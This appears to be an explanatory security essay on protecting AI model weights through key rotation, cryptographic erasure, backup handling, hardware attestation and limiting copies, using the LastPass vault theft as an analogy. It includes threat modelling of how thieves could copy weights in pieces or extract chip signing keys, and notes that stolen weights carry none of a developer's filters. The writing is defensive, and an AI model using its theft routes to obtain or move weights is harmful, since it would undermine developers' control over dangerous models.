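Backups stolen from the password manager LastPass stayed dangerous for years. In 2022, attackers downloaded backups of roughly 30 million customer vaults, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*. The vaults were encrypted, and many contained the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. Each vault's security depended on the customer's master password, and the attackers could guess passwords on their own computers for as long as they liked without being locked out.

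The time needed to guess a password depends on the password. At an assumed 100,000 guesses per second, an attacker gets through a list of a billion common passwords in under three hours. A password of twelve random lowercase letters could take 30,000 years.

TRM, a company that traces cryptocurrency, linked more than $28 million in thefts from late 2024 and early 2025 to the stolen vaults. It traced about $7 million more in another wave it identified in September 2025, three years after the break-in. TRM thinks this $35 million is only a fraction of the total. TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals* reports earlier findings by the wallet maker MetaMask that suggest losses near $100 million.

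TRM attributes the continuing thefts partly to customers who didn't change their master passwords. But a new master password protects only the vault that LastPass still stores. The stolen backup still opens with the password the customer had in 2022. Customers could instead protect their coins by moving them to a new wallet, so that the stolen keys opened an empty one.

A random 256-bit data key is far better than a master password because nobody can guess it. But a model developer is worse off than a LastPass customer who can move their cryptocurrency to a new wallet after a theft, because the weights in the stolen file will always work.

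Shares are an exception. A shareholder who keeps a share in a password manager or a passphrase-locked file runs the same risk as those customers. A refresh protects against this, as moving the coins did, by making the stolen share useless.

### Erasing a backup without touching it

A developer with hundreds of backup tapes in a vault would have to fetch each one to delete a single checkpoint. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) avoids this by encrypting each file on the tape under its own key and keeping all the keys in a small table. Deleting a key from the table makes the file unreadable on every tape, provided that no old copy of the table remains readable.

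Envelope encryption already has most of the parts. For a developer with 1,000 checkpoints on tape who wants to get rid of one, the procedure is:

1. Create a new root key.
2. Rewrap the data keys of the other 999 checkpoints under it.
3. Back up the new wrapped keys, about 40 KB in total, and test them.
4. Destroy the old root key and its shares.

The old tapes still hold all 1,000 files and the old wrapped keys, but nobody can unwrap those keys any more. The 999 files that the developer wants remain readable because their data keys haven't changed and the developer has new wrapped copies of them. The unwanted file is unreadable. Deleting a file by rewrapping takes almost no work, since no one has to touch the tapes.

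The general name for the method is cryptographic erasure, which means making data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. NIST accepts it in its guidelines on clearing storage devices, SP 800-88, whose second revision came out in September 2025. The main conditions are easy to state:

- The system encrypted the data before writing it, so no unencrypted version lies underneath.
- The cipher and the key are strong enough to protect the data for as long as it matters.
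- The owner can find and destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies left with a third party for safekeeping. If another key wraps it, destroying that other key will do.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. For the root key, it covers the hardware security module, its backups and the shares. It also covers unwrapped data keys, such as those in the memory of a server that loaded the checkpoint last week.

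Splitting the root key helps here, because the key is unrecoverable once fewer than three shares remain. If each shareholder has a 10% chance of leaving a copy of their share somewhere, the chance that at least three do, allowing the key to survive, is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one person held the whole key. The risk grows with each epoch, since any three shares from the same epoch give the same root key. After ten epochs it is about 8%, assuming that lapses in different epochs are independent. A forgetful person probably forgets every year, so the true figure depends on who the shareholders are. It is easier to be confident of destroying a root key that has been in use for only a year or two, which is a reason to replace it apart from the risk of theft.

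Cryptographic erasure works only against people who don't have the key. Anyone who copied the data key before it was destroyed can still read the tape, and stopping them requires overwriting or shredding the tape itself.

### Backups that nobody may delete

Many organizations deliberately keep backups that they can't delete. Ransomware gangs erase backups before demanding money, and a careless script can do as much damage, so storage systems offer retention locks that stop everyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a file before a set date.

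A retention lock on backups preserves ciphertext that old data keys can still decrypt. Consider a developer who re-encrypts the checkpoint every January and locks a backup of the new version for three years. From the third year on, the locked storage holds backups under three different data keys. A thief who copies the current data key in July has two and a half years to obtain a file it decrypts, compared with six months if the developer kept no backups.

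Cryptographic erasure undermines the lock, because an attacker who can destroy the root key can make every backup unreadable without getting past the lock. Keeping a copy of the root key in locked storage would prevent this, but then the developer couldn't revoke anything until the lock expired.

The schedule in the previous section already calls for separate data keys for the servers' copy and the archive, which removes much of this conflict. The servers' copy needs no backup, because the developer can make a new one from the archive. Locked storage then contains only files encrypted with the archive's data key. That key never enters a serving machine, so a data key stolen from a server can't decrypt any backup. The root key stays outside locked storage, and the five shareholders protect it from both loss and theft.

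A legal duty to keep data is less flexible. If a court orders a company to preserve a model as evidence, destroying the model's key would probably count as destroying the evidence, even if all 4 TB of encrypted weights remain intact. The developer should record such duties alongside both the keys and the files, and check that record before retiring a root key. It should do the same if it has promised to preserve a model's weights, as Anthropic has.

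### Where the copies are

The "destroy" columns in the table apply only if the developer can find every old copy. Weights tend to spread, and a new key has no effect on the copies in most of the places they end up.

| Place | Form | Effect of a new data key |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas in other data centers | Encrypted | None until the developer replaces each replica |
| Snapshots and tapes | Encrypted under the key in use at the time | None |
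| Research machines | Sometimes plain, often altered | None |
| Cloud partners that run the model | Encrypted in storage, plain in use | Depends on the partner deleting the old file |
| Memory of serving machines | Plain | None |

Altered copies are easy to miss. A researcher might train the 4 TB checkpoint a little further for an experiment, or compress it to four bits per weight, which produces a file of about 1.06 TB that works nearly as well. The new file has a different name, size and hash, and perhaps a different key or none, but a thief could use it in place of the original.

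Earlier checkpoints can cause the same problem as old copies, because the second-to-last checkpoint of a training job is almost as good as the finished model. Re-encrypting only the final checkpoint protects very little if the previous dozen remain under a leaked data key, so the developer has to treat the whole series as one secret.

RAND's 2024 study recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls, and reducing the number of people with access. Simple arithmetic supports this advice. If a developer has a 1% chance of overlooking any given copy during a cleanup, the chance of missing at least one is about 5% with five copies, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. The 1% is a guess, but the chance of missing a copy would rise with the number of copies at other rates too.

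### How well do the labs protect their weights?

How often an attacker ends up in the bottom two rows of the table depends on their skill and on the developer's security. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of the five levels in RAND's framework for protecting weights. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers, which takes level 4 or 5.

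Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed how the report characterized the assessments and said RAND had done them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

An outside assessment can miss defenses that a company doesn't disclose, but Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 supports the same conclusion. According to Faisal, the report lists sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and that no other leading developer met the bar either. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also puts the leading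 companies at roughly level 3.

New keys help least against these attackers. A state that can break into a serving cluster can read unencrypted weights from memory, and an insider who runs the model may not need a key. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. All three measures make the file harder to obtain. Mehta adds that they could slow the companies' work on new models, which may explain why the companies haven't gone further.

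An incident in the August report shows that canceling access can be enough when the weights haven't been stolen. In spring 2026, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Canceling access ended the matter because nobody had taken any weights. It would not have stopped someone who had stolen the weight file and its data key.

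### Weights on someone else's machines

Customers increasingly ask developers to run their models on hardware the customer controls, such as a government's own cloud. The customer then has the encrypted file permanently, and the developer can control access to the weights only through the key.

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released an open standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it releases a key:

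1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that it can use only once.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the developer requires it, produces signed evidence that ties the challenge to a fingerprint of the running program and to a key for receiving the reply. This is called attestation.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, confirms that nobody has revoked them, and makes sure the evidence is fresh.
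4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The developer can withdraw access by having the broker refuse the next request. This resembles canceling an API key, and it should work equally well if the decryption key and the decrypted weights never leave the protected hardware. However, a program that is already running has both in memory, so a refusal takes full effect only when that program stops and wipes them.

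The standard is still a preview. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the model's program in one ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Anyone who plans to rely on the standard would still need to test the hardware separately.

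A more serious limit, according to Pogorelec, is that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from the approved chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Researchers have carried out such physical attacks, and a customer has the time and physical access they require. An attacker who succeeds gets the decryption key for a file they already have, so withdrawing access afterward can't stop them from decrypting it.

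If each customer's file were encrypted under a different data key, a leaked key would open only that customer's file. But every file contains the same model, so one successful extraction from any of them exposes the model, and the arrangement is only as secure as its least careful customer.

### How long does a stolen model matter?

A thief who takes the encrypted file today and finds the key in three years has a three-year-old model. Whether that is a problem depends on how quickly other models match its capabilities.

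Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the US lead over China at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index had already found the lead largely gone. Others told Axios that good test results don't mean Chinese companies have the computing power to compete at the very top. Moonshot has released K3 and K3.1 Pro since then, so the lead may now be shorter. On any of these estimates, a company that wants to compete using a stolen model has to use it within about a year. After a delay like the one that made the LastPass backups so profitable, a commercial thief would have a model worse than those anyone can download for free.

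A model's lead also fades faster in some abilities than in others. A model that China's Zhipu AI released in June matched the latest American models at finding security bugs but lagged behind them in other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*.

Dangerous abilities last longer than commercial value. A model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon will still be able to in ten years. Hacking ability probably ages faster, because software companies fix the flaws that models find, though many old systems never get the fixes. The developer's filters offer no protection, because a thief gets the weights without them. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in how much their filters block, so a thief who stole the generally available model would also have the restricted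 one.

The extra danger from a theft shrinks if someone publishes an equally capable model. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. From then on, a criminal has no need to steal a similar model. Nobody can predict when this will happen for a particular ability.

A checkpoint's abilities beyond those of freely available models are therefore a better guide to which old backups matter than age alone. An old tape with a leaked data key is a minor worry if its checkpoint has no such abilities. But if the checkpoint scored high in tests of biological or chemical weapons capability, the developer should track down its old copies even if the model is otherwise outdated.

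### Is rotation just ceremony?

A skeptic could argue that rotation does little to protect model weights. A leaked password can be replaced, but a new key changes only the encryption around the weights, so anyone who has already read them keeps them. People who never had a key were already shut out. Rotation can therefore matter only against someone who has either the key or the encrypted weights and gets the other after the change, from an updated copy. On this view, such attackers hardly exist, because the machines from which one can steal a data key also hold the decrypted weights. Each re-encryption also puts the weights and a new key in memory again, so the skeptic would have the developer use the time to guard its servers instead.

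Much of this is right. It applies fully to a cloud service that creates a new key version each year and keeps all the old ones, and to re-encrypting an archive that no one has opened. It also explains why most entries in the table are "Yes".

The claim that nobody has only half of what they need is the weak point, because an intruder on a serving machine can copy the 32-byte data key almost instantly but may need months to copy the 4 TB encrypted file. If the developer's monitoring would catch any transfer of more than 10 GB a day, copying the whole file undetected takes 400 days. If the developer re-encrypts the file under a new data key after 100 days and destroys the old version, the thief can decrypt only the quarter of the model already copied. This works only if the thief can't get the new key as well. Re-encryption doesn't change the weights, so an intruder who gets each new data key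 can keep copying from the same point and combine the decrypted pieces.

Shares are an even clearer case of partial theft. A thief may need years to collect three of them, and regular refreshes make that much harder.

A developer keeps producing new weights, so the skeptic is also wrong to treat the weights as one secret. A new root key protects models that don't exist yet, which are the ones a thief would most want.

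Guarding the servers and limiting the number of copies should still come first, since a new key can't protect a file that has already been stolen. Much of the value of changing a key comes from destroying the old key and the copies encrypted with it, which is the step developers are most likely to skip.
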